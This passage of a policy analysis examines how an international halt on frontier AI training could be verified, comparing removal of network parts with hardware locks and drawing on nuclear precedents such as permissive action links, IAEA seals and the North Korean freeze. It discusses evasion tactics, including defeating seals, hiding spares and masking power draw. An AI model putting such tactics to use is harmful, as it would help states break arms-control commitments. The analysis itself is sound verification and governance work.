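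### Whether others could respond in time

Other governments need time to confirm a violation, agree on a response and put that response into effect. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement provides for sanctions and visa bans and, if those fail, for disrupting the project. If confirmation takes a week, the decision three weeks and effective action another 30 days, the total is 58 days.

If others noticed a 100-day run only on its 60th day, they would have 40 days left, which is too few whether the refit had taken ten days or six months.

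If the alarm is raised on the first day, even the fast case leaves 109 days, almost twice the time needed to respond. The refit adds only ten days, but that delay can still be useful if others can reliably detect the work.

The seal on the warehouse would not provide this alarm if the owner used parts from elsewhere. In both the fast and the middle case, the stored switches and transceivers stay in the warehouse, so inspectors would have to notice the replacements in the data hall or treat being barred from the hall as the alarm.

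Outside observers would probably see less when a company reassembles a cluster than when it builds a new data centre. The Information's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* reports that a competitor's employees flew over Colossus in a propeller plane and photographed it. They noted the gas turbines Musk had brought in and looked for signs of how xAI cooled the servers. A refitted hall would already have its power and cooling, so such a flight might show only some extra lorries and cars.

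In the fast case, smaller runs leave too little time to respond even if others notice immediately. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be finished after 27 days, a month before the response took effect. In the middle case it would be finished after 80 days, so others would have to notice within the first 22 days. At that point the parts would still be on order and the data hall would look unchanged.

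### The race to reassemble

Two countries that have stored their parts may fear each other's preparations, as critics of nuclear de-alerting expected. Suppose two rivals have the same cluster and plan the same 100-day run, but one reassembles its cluster at the speed of the fast case and the other at the speed of the middle case. If they start reassembly on the same day, the first finishes its run on day 110 and the second on day 163. If the slower country starts two weeks later, when it notices the other's work, it finishes 67 days behind.

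A 67-day lead could matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and 67 days is more than a third of that. Whether the lead would be decisive depends on what the new model can do, especially whether it can speed up further AI research.

The country that takes longer to reassemble its cluster has more reason to start first. Its rival can begin up to 53 days later and still finish no later, so to keep up, the slower country would have to start when it might only suspect that its rival plans to do the same. It would also be tempted to train crews and collect parts in secret, and its rival could mistake those precautions for a breakout.

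Equal delays would remove this pressure but not the advantage of moving first. If both countries need 63 days and one starts two weeks before the other notices, it still finishes two weeks ahead. Longer delays do not shrink that lead, but they help by leaving more time to stop the country that moved first.

Applying the same rule to both countries may also fail to equalise their delays. Suppose inspectors removed the 65,536 network cards as well, and refitting each took half an hour. The faster country's 600 technicians would need about seven more days and the slower country's 300 about 14, so the gap would grow from 53 days to 60. Eliminating the hidden stock would work better. If both countries had to wait 28 days for parts, the faster one's reassembly time would rise from ten days to 36 and the gap would fall to 27.

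If one country had more accelerators, its breakout time would be shorter even if both countries took equally long to reassemble their clusters. With twice as many, it could finish the same training run in about 50 days instead of 100, so its reassembly would have to take about 50 days longer for the breakout times to match. Its government would probably resist such a rule, especially if it doubted that inspectors could find the other country's spares.

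The slower country has less need to race if it can stop its rival's run. In the nuclear debate, submarines at sea were supposed to make racing unnecessary. Here, a long training run could do the same, because a response that takes 58 days would finish well before a 110-day breakout. But the response also has to work, and sanctions might not stop a government that expected to win within months. The slower country might then turn to sabotage or an attack on the data centre. A 58-day response would also be too late to stop the 27-day breakout with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As algorithms improve, runs of that size will produce more capable models, so the pressure to race is likely to grow the longer the halt lasts.

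## Would a code lock work better than removing parts?

A lock built into the accelerators would have two advantages over removing parts. It would restrict the component that is hardest to replace, and it would keep working even after a government expelled the inspectors. But a lock doesn't stop anyone who has the code, and the accelerators now in data centres don't have locks that could withstand a government determined to break them, so if a halt began soon, its members would have to start by removing parts.

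### Locks for weapons on allied bases

The nuclear counterpart is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The idea gained support around 1960, when allied aircraft in Europe stood ready carrying American bombs. O'Reilly's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a sentry at a German airfield who planned to shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without American permission. Harold Agnew, an American nuclear physicist, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reports that a congressional committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons.

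President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units, in a directive of June 1962 known as NSAM 160. The directive, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. It lists four possible aims for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
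- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use. To keep a foreign power from using the weapon, it would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers had not yet made possible. An AI halt always involves this hardest case, because the government that might break the halt already has the accelerators.

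Wiesner expected a crash programme to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964, but it took far longer. Steven Bellovin, a computer-security researcher, found that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and that half the locks in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks. His slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), also explain why the generals stopped resisting. They had feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable, but locks let them keep weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Separate storage, by contrast, keeps weapons back from the front.

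### How the lock works, and whom it stops

The details are secret, and Bellovin infers much of the design from declassified papers and engineering reports. A PAL blocks a step that every weapon of its type must go through before it can detonate. The right code unblocks that step. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones.

The limit on tries matters because a short code is easy to guess by brute force. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and someone entering one every five seconds could try them all in 58 days. If the weapon allowed only ten attempts, the chance of success would be one in 100,000.

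Designers put the lock deep inside the weapon, behind a tamper-resistant skin, so that nobody can simply cut it off and connect the parts behind it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be like performing a tonsillectomy "from the wrong end". According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the weapon also requires two different codes at about the same time, so one person can't arm it alone.

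None of this restrains a government that holds the codes. Wiesner noted that officials could keep the codes at any level of command, and could restore a weapon to its former readiness by giving its code to the American officer guarding it. A PAL therefore delays whoever holds the code only by the time needed to send and enter a few digits.

It is uncertain how long a code lock would delay a state that has the weapon but not the code. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine physically held a large nuclear arsenal, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons, so the locks never had to withstand years of work by its engineers.

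### Eight zeros

A lock can also fail because its owner doesn't want it to work. Blair, a former launch officer and an advocate of de-alerting, alleged in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the air force kept the unlock code for Minuteman missiles in American silos at 00000000 until 1977. He said it did so because it worried more about delays than about an unauthorised launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told Congress such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

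In his reply, Blair (2015) quotes the launch crews' manuals. In the 1973 manual, the normal setting of the code switches is eight zeros, and the launch checklist has no step for entering a code before crews turn a switch. The 1978 manual adds that step. Blair also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. In 1977 the command wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. According to the history, it first had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres.

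The documents support Blair's account. Before 1977 the crews apparently had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, because the command could not have removed a code that its crews didn't have. The denial may still be true in the narrow sense that no crew ever enabled a Minuteman to fight a war.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the Minuteman code was not a PAL, because it controlled the missile and not the warhead. He adds that PALs were meant to protect captured weapons and had nothing to do with American launch officers. The first point is correct, but the second is overstated, since Wiesner's aims included control over American forces. For AI hardware, the equivalent of eight zeros would be a licence that the data centre's owner could issue to itself.

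### Licences that expire

The simplest AI lock is a licence that someone has to renew. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes several such locks and suggests that new firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) could make existing accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorises them.

Under offline licensing, the issuer would write a short message containing an accelerator's identity and an expiry date, and sign it with a secret cryptographic key. The owner would copy the message to the accelerator, which would not need an internet connection. The firmware would check the signature and let the accelerator run until the licence expired. Two existing features would protect this check. Secure Boot makes a device refuse firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, and rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling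 an older version without the check.

Storing parts delays the start of a training run, whereas an expiring licence would interrupt a run already under way. With its network intact, the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators would need 17 days for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 100 days for one of 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If licences lasted 30 days and the government broke the agreement just after a renewal, the government could finish the smaller run but not the larger one. Seven-day licences would stop both runs, but a late renewal would interrupt lawful work sooner.

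A plain licence covers both training and answering users, so refusing to renew it would shut down a country's chatbots along with its forbidden training run. That might deter a government from breaking the halt, but it would also give whoever issues the licence a powerful means of coercion.

### FlexHEG

A more selective lock would check what the accelerators were doing. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose FlexHEG, which combines a "guarantee processor" with a secure enclosure. The processor would monitor an accelerator's work and compare it with agreed rules, and the enclosure would protect the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The rules could, for example, limit the number of operations in a training run spread over many accelerators. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes the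 same combination but treats enforcement as optional, so owners could use it only to prove what they had done.

In the most robust version that *Technical Options* describes, the guarantee processor has direct access to the accelerator's data path, so nobody has to trust the accelerator's own reports. One way to build it would be to modify the network card. Like a PAL, the processor would control a path that the forbidden activity has to use.

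To verify past work, the enclosure only has to show whether someone has opened it. Enforcing a promise about the future would require a stronger enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules. This is close to the self-destruction that Wiesner wanted for seized weapons.

FlexHEG remains mostly a design. The known prototypes cover parts of it, such as a device that measures an accelerator's power use from outside and Amodo's limiter for the traffic of each tray. *Technical Options* set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, but its own estimates suggest that built-in hardware would take much longer:

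- one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs;
- another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older accelerators are no longer useful for frontier development;
- 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, from the day a manufacturer starts serious work.

A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish this transition between late 2030 and late 2034. A halt could prolong it, because the estimate assumes that the world keeps adding computing power quickly, so that new accelerators soon outnumber old ones. If the parties capped production, the old ones would remain a large share of the total for as long as they worked.

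Retrofitting would be quicker. A guarantee processor could go into a spare slot in the server or replace an existing component, but an owner could separate it from the accelerator more easily. Firmware would be the quickest option but also the weakest, because it would rely on the limited physical security of existing devices.

### The law in 2026

The closest American legislation, the Chip Security Act, deals with where advanced AI chips are, not with what they do. It would require a way to check their location, such as inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the commerce secretary up to a year to impose this requirement on chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

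The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately told him they could comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed it.

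Location checks would help inspectors find undeclared accelerators, but they would not stop a declared cluster from training. The rule also covers only chips abroad, so a halt that relied on it would put foreign owners under American supervision and exempt data centres in the United States.

### Lock and removal compared

| | Licence in firmware | Built-in FlexHEG | Removing switches and transceivers |
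|---|---|---|---|
| Time to apply | Shortest of the locks; no firm estimate | 3.7 to 7.9 years | About 18 days for 300 technicians, if removal takes as long as refitting |
| Existing accelerators | Yes, if their firmware is secure enough | No | Yes |
| Who can reverse it | Whoever can sign licences or firmware | The parties that must approve new rules | The custodian, or an owner with replacements |
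| What an inspector can see | Only signed reports | Signed reports and an intact enclosure | Empty slots |
| Effect of a hidden flaw | May free every accelerator of that type | The same | Missed parts still need installing |
| Cost to lawful use | None until a licence lapses, then everything stops | Extra hardware and some false alarms | Trouble with models that need several racks |

The strongest argument for removing parts is that a code lock could have a hidden flaw. Such a flaw might let the owner unlock the whole cluster without anyone entering the hall, whereas refitting the example cluster takes about 43,000 hours of labour in the middle estimate, even if the owner has all the parts. The same flaw would probably exist in every data centre with that model of accelerator, and inspectors would see no change in the racks.

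Flaws can also benefit the lock's designer. When the United States considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch that would let the Americans disable their weapons. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect similar suspicions about AI chips. If one bloc designed the licence mechanism for another bloc's accelerators, it might deliberately leave a flaw that it could later use to restrict them.

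Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs, joint development or duplicate parts. With duplicates, each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could secretly unlock an accelerator. But either could still lock one by making its processor give a wrong output, so duplication does more to enforce a halt than to protect lawful users.

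*Technical Options* considers adding 1% to 2% to the cost of a data centre tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations demand it. If the example cluster's $687 million network is 10% of its total cost, the cluster costs about $6.9 billion. Five percent of that is about $340 million, or half the value of the equipment that removal would leave idle in a warehouse. Duplicate parts might double the $340 million. False alarms would add to it, because an enclosure that reacts to tampering permanently disables the accelerator. At one false alarm a year for every 1,000 accelerators, the cluster would lose about 66 accelerators a year.

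### Splitting the code

If a single government can issue licences, the lock doesn't bind that government. The United States could order Nvidia to sign any licence it wanted, and China could do the same with Huawei. Splitting the authority to issue licences between several parties would allow the lock to constrain its own makers.

Suppose the accelerators accept a permission only if at least *k* of *n* key holders sign it. Then any *k* holders can grant permission, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by refusing to sign. With five holders and a threshold of four, four can grant permission and two can block it. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, raising the threshold makes improper permission harder to obtain but obstruction easier.

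Different decisions could have different thresholds. Permission for a large training run might need all five signatures, so any party could veto it. Renewing permission to serve users might need only two, so shutting down the chatbots would take four refusals. Unlike a plain licence, which permits either everything or nothing, FlexHEG could apply both rules, because it is meant to recognise different kinds of work and let different changes require different approvals.

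Splitting the licence key is not enough if the manufacturer alone can still sign firmware. The manufacturer could issue a new version without the licence check, and the accelerators would accept it as a normal update. The same parties would therefore have to approve firmware too, which would slow down urgent security fixes.

The key holders must also answer to different governments. The Soviet Union declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971 and, according to Bellovin, relied on the army, the KGB and a political officer to watch one another. This arrangement may have stopped a rogue officer, but all three served the same state.

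### Using both

The American programme of 1962 combined the two methods. Some bombs could not take the new electromechanical lock, so Wiesner proposed putting a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a small part that the bomb needed to work. The plug would be kept in a safe that could destroy its contents. A thief would have to defeat the lock and obtain the plug.

An AI halt could similarly use removal for the training network and a lock for the front-end network that remains. A guarantee processor in each front-end network card could enforce the traffic limit that keeps the racks from training together. With one card per tray, the example cluster's 911 racks would need about 16,400 cards, or one for every four accelerators. This lock would be easier to add than one inside the accelerator, but also easier for an owner to replace, so inspectors would still have to check the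 cards.

Licences on the accelerators could follow once their security was good enough. They would still work if a government bought replacement switches on the market or trained inside a single rack, which removing parts would not prevent. But a government could work on refitting the parts and defeating the lock at the same time, so the two delays would not add up. If refitting took 63 days and defeating the lock took 90, the cluster would be ready after 90 days, not 153. If engineers had already found a flaw in the lock, the cluster would be ready after 63 days.

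## How could inspectors verify that stored parts stay in storage?

Inspectors would need to confirm that the declared parts are in storage, that they are genuine, and that the owner has no substitutes elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors have long experience checking that sealed material stays where it is, and switches and transceivers are easier to test than warheads. But nobody has a reliable way to show that a country has no spare network parts. Inspectors would do better to look for spares in the accelerator halls, where an owner would have to install them to use them.

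All of these checks concern physical objects, which is an advantage because inspectors could count crates and look at empty slots now. By contrast, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, although five years of serious effort might make it possible.

### Seals and cameras on the store

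The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't guard every container, so they rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or changed an item since they last measured it. To help keep that record, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras in 2023.

A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't keep anyone out. The agency uses three main kinds:

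- **Metal cap seals** have a number on the outside and unique markings inside, which staff record before issuing them. Inspectors replace the seal at each visit and take the old one to headquarters to compare the markings. The IAEA has used about 16,000 a year.
- **Fibre-optic seals** use a cable with many strands. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, which creates a unique pattern of light. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a new photograph at the next visit.
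- **Electronic seals** monitor a loop of fibre continuously and record the time of any opening.

The IAEA is replacing its older equipment. According to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors can check a new unpowered seal on the spot, and eight facilities in four states have a new electronic seal. Software now helps to review camera images at seven facilities in Canada. Five facilities in four states have laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a storage area and can be used instead of seals on individual containers. Laser curtains might also suit a warehouse where AI hardware parts are stored in many crates.

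The transceivers from the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators would fit into one shipping container, and the 5,120 switches might fill another five. Putting two seals on each container would take 12 seals. Sealing every crate would take about 2,500, assuming each crate holds 200 transceivers or ten switches. That is almost a tenth of the number of seals the IAEA verifies in a year. Sealing only the containers is much cheaper, but a single undetected opening would give access to all the transceivers.

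Inspectors can maintain continuity of knowledge only while they or their instruments can monitor the site. The IAEA's director general told its board in June 2026 that the agency had lost continuity for the nuclear material at the Iranian sites attacked a year earlier, because inspectors had been unable to visit them for almost a year. After a similar gap at a store of network parts, inspectors would have to count and test everything again. In Ukraine, unattended cameras and sensors have helped the agency maintain continuity where inspectors had trouble getting in. Seals and cameras cannot stop an owner who no longer minds being caught, as North Korea showed when it removed the IAEA's seals in 2002.

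### How far to trust a seal

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that tried to open seals without leaving evidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) reported 132 successful entries on 94 different seals, which ranged from adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. The team had defeated every seal it studied. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed 198 seals. A later Argonne National Laboratory web page, *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, lists 244 seals studied in detail, so the two earlier counts probably overlap.

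*It's in the way that you use it*, an article in the trade magazine DC Velocity, reports that a team that tested seals could often defeat them in less than two minutes with easily available materials. The team found that electronic seals were often very easy to defeat, and that how people used a seal mattered more than which type they bought.

These results are a strong reason not to rely on seals alone. They are weaker evidence about the IAEA's newest seals, which came later, or about seals that are also monitored by camera. The IAEA says its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, but that figure measures how rarely the equipment broke down, not how well it resists tampering.

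Combining different devices makes tampering harder to hide. Suppose an intruder has a 50% chance of fooling the seal and a 10% chance of escaping the camera. The chance of escaping both is 5% if the two fail independently. An insider who could switch off the camera and knew how to open the seal would have a much better chance. The IAEA recently approved a dual system of containment and surveillance for a nuclear store in Brazil.

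The total volume of the parts also makes them slow to remove. Opening a seal may take two minutes, but emptying six containers takes forklifts and many hours. A person with a 40-litre rucksack could carry about 400 transceivers at a time and would need almost 1,000 trips to remove the full set.

### Checking that the parts are genuine

Inspectors could most easily confirm that the parts are genuine before technicians remove them, because a cluster can't train at full speed without a working network. Parts that the owner delivered in crates from a storeroom would be harder to verify. Inspectors could record the serial numbers, watch the technicians take out the parts, and seal the crates the same day. After that, they would need to retest the parts only if they lost continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record of the parts' custody.

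Several tests are available, and each would catch a different kind of fake:

- **Serial numbers** are easy to copy onto a false label. They become more useful when inspectors compare them with the maker's sales records, which would reveal duplicates and numbers that never existed.
- **Electronic identity** varies in strength. A transceiver stores its model and serial number in a small memory chip, which an owner may be able to rewrite. Many switches have a security chip with a secret key, which is much harder to copy, but inspectors have to trust the manufacturer.
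- **Weighing** quickly identifies crates that are empty or half full, but not dummies of the right weight.
- **X-rays** show whether the lasers and chips are present, but not whether they work.
- **Functional tests**, in which inspectors connect a part and send data through it at full speed, are the most convincing and the slowest.

Nuclear inspectors could not use most of these methods on a warhead, because its design is secret. Inspectors checking commercial parts could even disassemble a few of them.

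They would not have to test every part. Suppose a fraction *f* of the items are fake. A randomly chosen item is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* random checks all miss the fakes with probability of about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fraction *f* of the items are fake, inspectors need at least *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *f*) random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If 1% are fake, *n* is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005 = 298.1, so they need 299 checks.

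| Share of fakes | Random checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks barely depends on how many parts are stored. Inspectors would need 299 checks whether the store held 75,000 transceivers or 393,216, and about 290 for the 5,120 switches. At ten minutes per transceiver, six inspectors could test 299 in a little over eight hours.

An owner who replaced 1% of the example cluster's parts with fakes would keep about 3,900 transceivers and 51 switches, enough for roughly 650 accelerators. Doing the same at 100 clusters would yield enough parts to network a whole cluster. But if inspectors tested 299 transceivers from each cluster, they would almost certainly catch the owner.

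The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the sample and that their test recognises every fake. If the test missed half the fakes, they would need 598 checks to detect a 1% substitution. If 1% of the genuine transceivers had stopped working in storage, a sample of 299 would contain about three failed ones even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would have to open the failed parts to see whether they were broken or fake.

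### Why spare parts are harder to find than warheads

Under the nuclear plan to keep weapons away from their aircraft and missiles, inspectors need to visit only a limited number of places. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) explains that a responsible government has to guard and maintain its nuclear weapons, so it keeps them at dedicated sites that satellites can recognise. To verify that a country had no nuclear weapons at all, however, inspectors might need the right to visit virtually any facility on its territory.

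Unlike warheads, transceivers can be stored in a dry basement without guards, and they don't emit radiation that a detector could pick up. The example cluster alone has about 40 times as many transceivers as the world has available warheads. Transceivers are also legal to own, so inspectors who found 10,000 in a cloud company's storeroom would learn little unless the agreement limited spares.

No inspection system could give much confidence that a country has no substitutes for the stored parts anywhere, but inspectors could check whether anyone has connected substitutes to the declared accelerators.

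### A rehearsal at a Swiss missile base

On 8 March 2023, UNIDIR and its partners rehearsed an inspection of this kind at Menzingen, a former Swiss air-defence base with 32 bunkers. Six participants played inspectors, six played hosts and six played observers. The scenario followed Podvig and Serrat's plan, under which such bases should hold no nuclear weapons.

The inspectors gave two days' notice but named only Lucerne, the city where they would arrive. They named the base 43 hours later. Under the rules, the hosts then had an hour to stop moving any container or vehicle large enough to hold a weapon.

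At the base, the inspectors spent just over an hour comparing the buildings with the hosts' diagram. They found several structures missing from the diagram, including a bunker that the hosts refused to open. The inspectors measured its door and photographed it with an instant camera that could not connect to the internet. In a real inspection, a joint commission would have considered the dispute later.

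The inspectors then chose two of the declared bunkers to enter. The hosts had 90 minutes to prepare floor plans and cover anything sensitive. Inside, the inspectors measured objects, looked into boxes, tapped on containers and lifted one end of a pallet to judge its weight. Podvig calls visual inspection "surprisingly effective".

Closed containers were harder to inspect. Physicists tested two with radiation detectors, an exercise also described in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues. One container passed, but the second produced an "anomaly", so the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of weapons. Podvig's account describes the second container as empty, which would make the result a false alarm. The physicists had measured the background radiation outside the bunker, although they knew this was not ideal.

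Satellites helped somewhat. On the evening before the inspection, a commercial radar satellite apparently detected a vehicle moving near a building whose declared purpose the inspectors later challenged. But clouds blocked optical satellites in the preceding days, and only two of the six commercial providers the organisers approached could supply suitable images in time.

One of the experiment's main lessons was that inspectors should be allowed into every building. The rules had let the hosts mark some as "auxiliary" and keep them closed, which left the inspectors with doubts they could not resolve.

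### Looking for network parts in an accelerator hall

No one has published an account of a similar experiment in a data centre. Inspection there would probably be simpler in one respect, because inspectors can see whether a slot is empty without a radiation detector. They would check that the training-network cards had no transceivers, that the loose fibres still had caps on their ends, and that no switches had returned to the network rooms. If six inspectors spent three minutes on each of the example cluster's 911 racks, they would finish in about seven and a half hours. With less time, they could check 59 racks chosen at random. If 5% of the racks had been reconnected, they would have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

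The inspectors would also need access to the neighbouring rooms. A cheating owner would be most likely to hide switches there, because they could be kept behind a locked door and connected by fibres run through the wall.

Menzingen's 43 hours of notice would give staff far too much time to remove the transceivers before an inspection. At two minutes per transceiver, 600 technicians could remove all of them in about 22 working hours, or only those in the network cards in less than four. Removing and reinstalling them would interrupt the training run at every inspection, but the inspectors would find empty slots. A rule against moving large containers would not help much, because staff could carry transceivers out in their bags.

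Visits at a few hours' notice would be better, and permanent cameras in the hall better still. Inspectors could also fit a sealed cover over each rack's network ports, which would take 911 seals, compared with 65,536 to seal every slot. But technicians would have to break a seal for each repair behind the cover, and if they did so often, a violation could pass for a routine repair.

Power meters might reveal training between inspectors' visits, because accelerators that train together cause sudden jumps in a site's power draw, while answering users' questions draws power more evenly because the questions arrive at different times. But an owner could smooth out the jumps with batteries or by giving waiting accelerators pointless work. The average draw would reveal less, because a busy chatbot can also use most of a hall's power. Heat measurements have the same weakness. Both methods would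 work much better in a hall where no work is permitted, because any sustained power use there would be suspicious.

### How often inspectors would need to visit

The IAEA inspects more often and more intensively where a state would need less time to make a weapon. Its shortest category covers any route to a weapon that would take two years or less. The breakout times estimated earlier for the example cluster, 12 to 275 days, would all be in that category.

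The right interval depends on when the work becomes visible. In the middle estimate, the owner spends 28 days obtaining parts, and a visitor to the hall during that time would notice nothing. If other governments need 58 days to respond, the longest safe interval is:

inspection interval = breakout time − days before installation begins − 58 days

For a run of 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the middle case gives 163 − 28 − 58 = 77 days. The other cases follow in the same way:

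| Operations in the run | Fast reassembly | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | No interval is short enough | No interval is short enough | 78 days |
| 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 50 days | 77 days | 161 days |

Monthly visits would be enough for the larger run, provided the inspectors recognised the work at once. In the fast and middle cases for the smaller run, governments would have to either agree in advance on a faster response or learn of the purchases before the parts reached the hall.

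Visits on a fixed schedule let an owner start reassembling the hardware as soon as the inspectors leave. Purely random visits can leave long gaps. If inspectors had a 1-in-30 chance of coming on any given day, there would be an 18% chance that none came for 50 days. A regular monthly visit with occasional surprise visits in between would avoid both problems.

The world's 20.2 million frontier accelerators would make up about 308 clusters of this size, so monthly visits would total roughly 3,700 a year. That is close to the workload of the IAEA, which carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations in 2024 and had 858 safeguards staff in 2022. Many accelerators are in smaller groups, which would increase the number of visits. Inspectors would need to pay more attention to the halls than to the store, because an owner with replacement parts could install them without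 ever opening the store.

### False alarms and secrets

If 1% of those 3,700 visits produced a false alarm, governments would face about 37 a year, or one every ten days. They might start to ignore the alarms, or respond to an innocent repair as if it were a breakout. An agreement could require a second visit within a day or two before anyone announced a violation. Menzingen's method of recording a dispute for a commission would be too slow if the commission took weeks to meet, since the fast estimate for reassembly is ten days.

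An owner's refusal to allow a second visit would be a better reason for concern than a loose fibre or a broken seal. Podvig and his co-authors observe that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that in most past cases the most reliable sign was a government's unwillingness to cooperate. This is also a reason to give owners an easy way to clear themselves, such as letting inspectors into a disputed room after staff have covered the equipment.

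Some hosts will refuse inspectors' requests in order to protect secrets, even when nobody is cheating. Harack and colleagues describe a conflict between the openness a state needs to prove compliance and the security it may lose by being open. Checking for missing parts keeps this conflict fairly small because inspectors need to see network ports and network rooms, but not the models, the users' questions or the training data. Staff could turn off screens and cover other equipment, as the hosts did at Menzingen, and owners could erase the settings and records in their switches before storing them. Detailed power readings are more sensitive because they could reveal how busy a company's services are, so a meter might send only an alarm.

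A company or government could begin verifying storage before any treaty existed. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose that states demonstrate their own compliance to an international audience by following a detailed published procedure, using open data and perhaps independent observers. An owner of AI hardware could publish the serial numbers of its stored switches and let observers choose which racks to examine. Rivals would learn something about the declared halls, but they would have no right to look for accelerators the owner had not declared.

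## Who should hold the sealed parts?

Inspectors can report that someone has opened a store of network parts, but whether anyone can prevent it depends on who has custody. An owner would find it hardest to reopen a store that an international body controls in a third country. Such a store would delay the United States or China by only a few weeks, because both can make or requisition substitutes. It would be a much stronger restraint on countries that make no network parts.

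### The owner's country, under foreign seal

In the simplest arrangement, the owner's government keeps the parts on its own territory and foreign inspectors seal the building. North Korea accepted similar terms in 1994 under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States. It froze a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and three other facilities. In return, it was to receive two modern power reactors, and oil in the meantime. IAEA inspectors lived at the site to monitor the freeze.

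In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme. North Korea denied making the admission. In November, the consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries. Kerr, in *North Korea Chronology*, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* record what followed:

| Date | Event | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea writes to the IAEA that it is ending the freeze, and asks it to remove its seals and cameras | 0 |
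| 21 or 22 December | North Korea starts cutting the seals and disabling the cameras | 9 or 10 |
| 27 December | It orders the inspectors to leave | 15 |
| 31 December | The inspectors leave | 19 |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29 |
| 12 February | The IAEA's board refers the case to the UN Security Council | 62 |
| 27 February | US officials confirm that the reactor is running again | 77 |

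Other governments had plenty of warning. North Korea announced its plans in writing, and the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that two resident inspectors told their headquarters about the broken seals and covered cameras. But the inspectors could not protect the 8,000 spent fuel rods at the site, which contained enough plutonium for several weapons. By late April 2003, North Korea had told American officials that it had finished processing the rods.

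The Security Council expressed "concern" on 9 April, 118 days after the letter. The earlier estimate that governments could confirm a violation and respond effectively within 58 days therefore looks optimistic, unless they agree on the response in advance.

A seal on a government's own territory lasts only as long as that government allows it. Inspectors sealed the Yongbyon facilities again in 2007, but in September 2008 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove the seals from the plutonium plant, and the agency did so.

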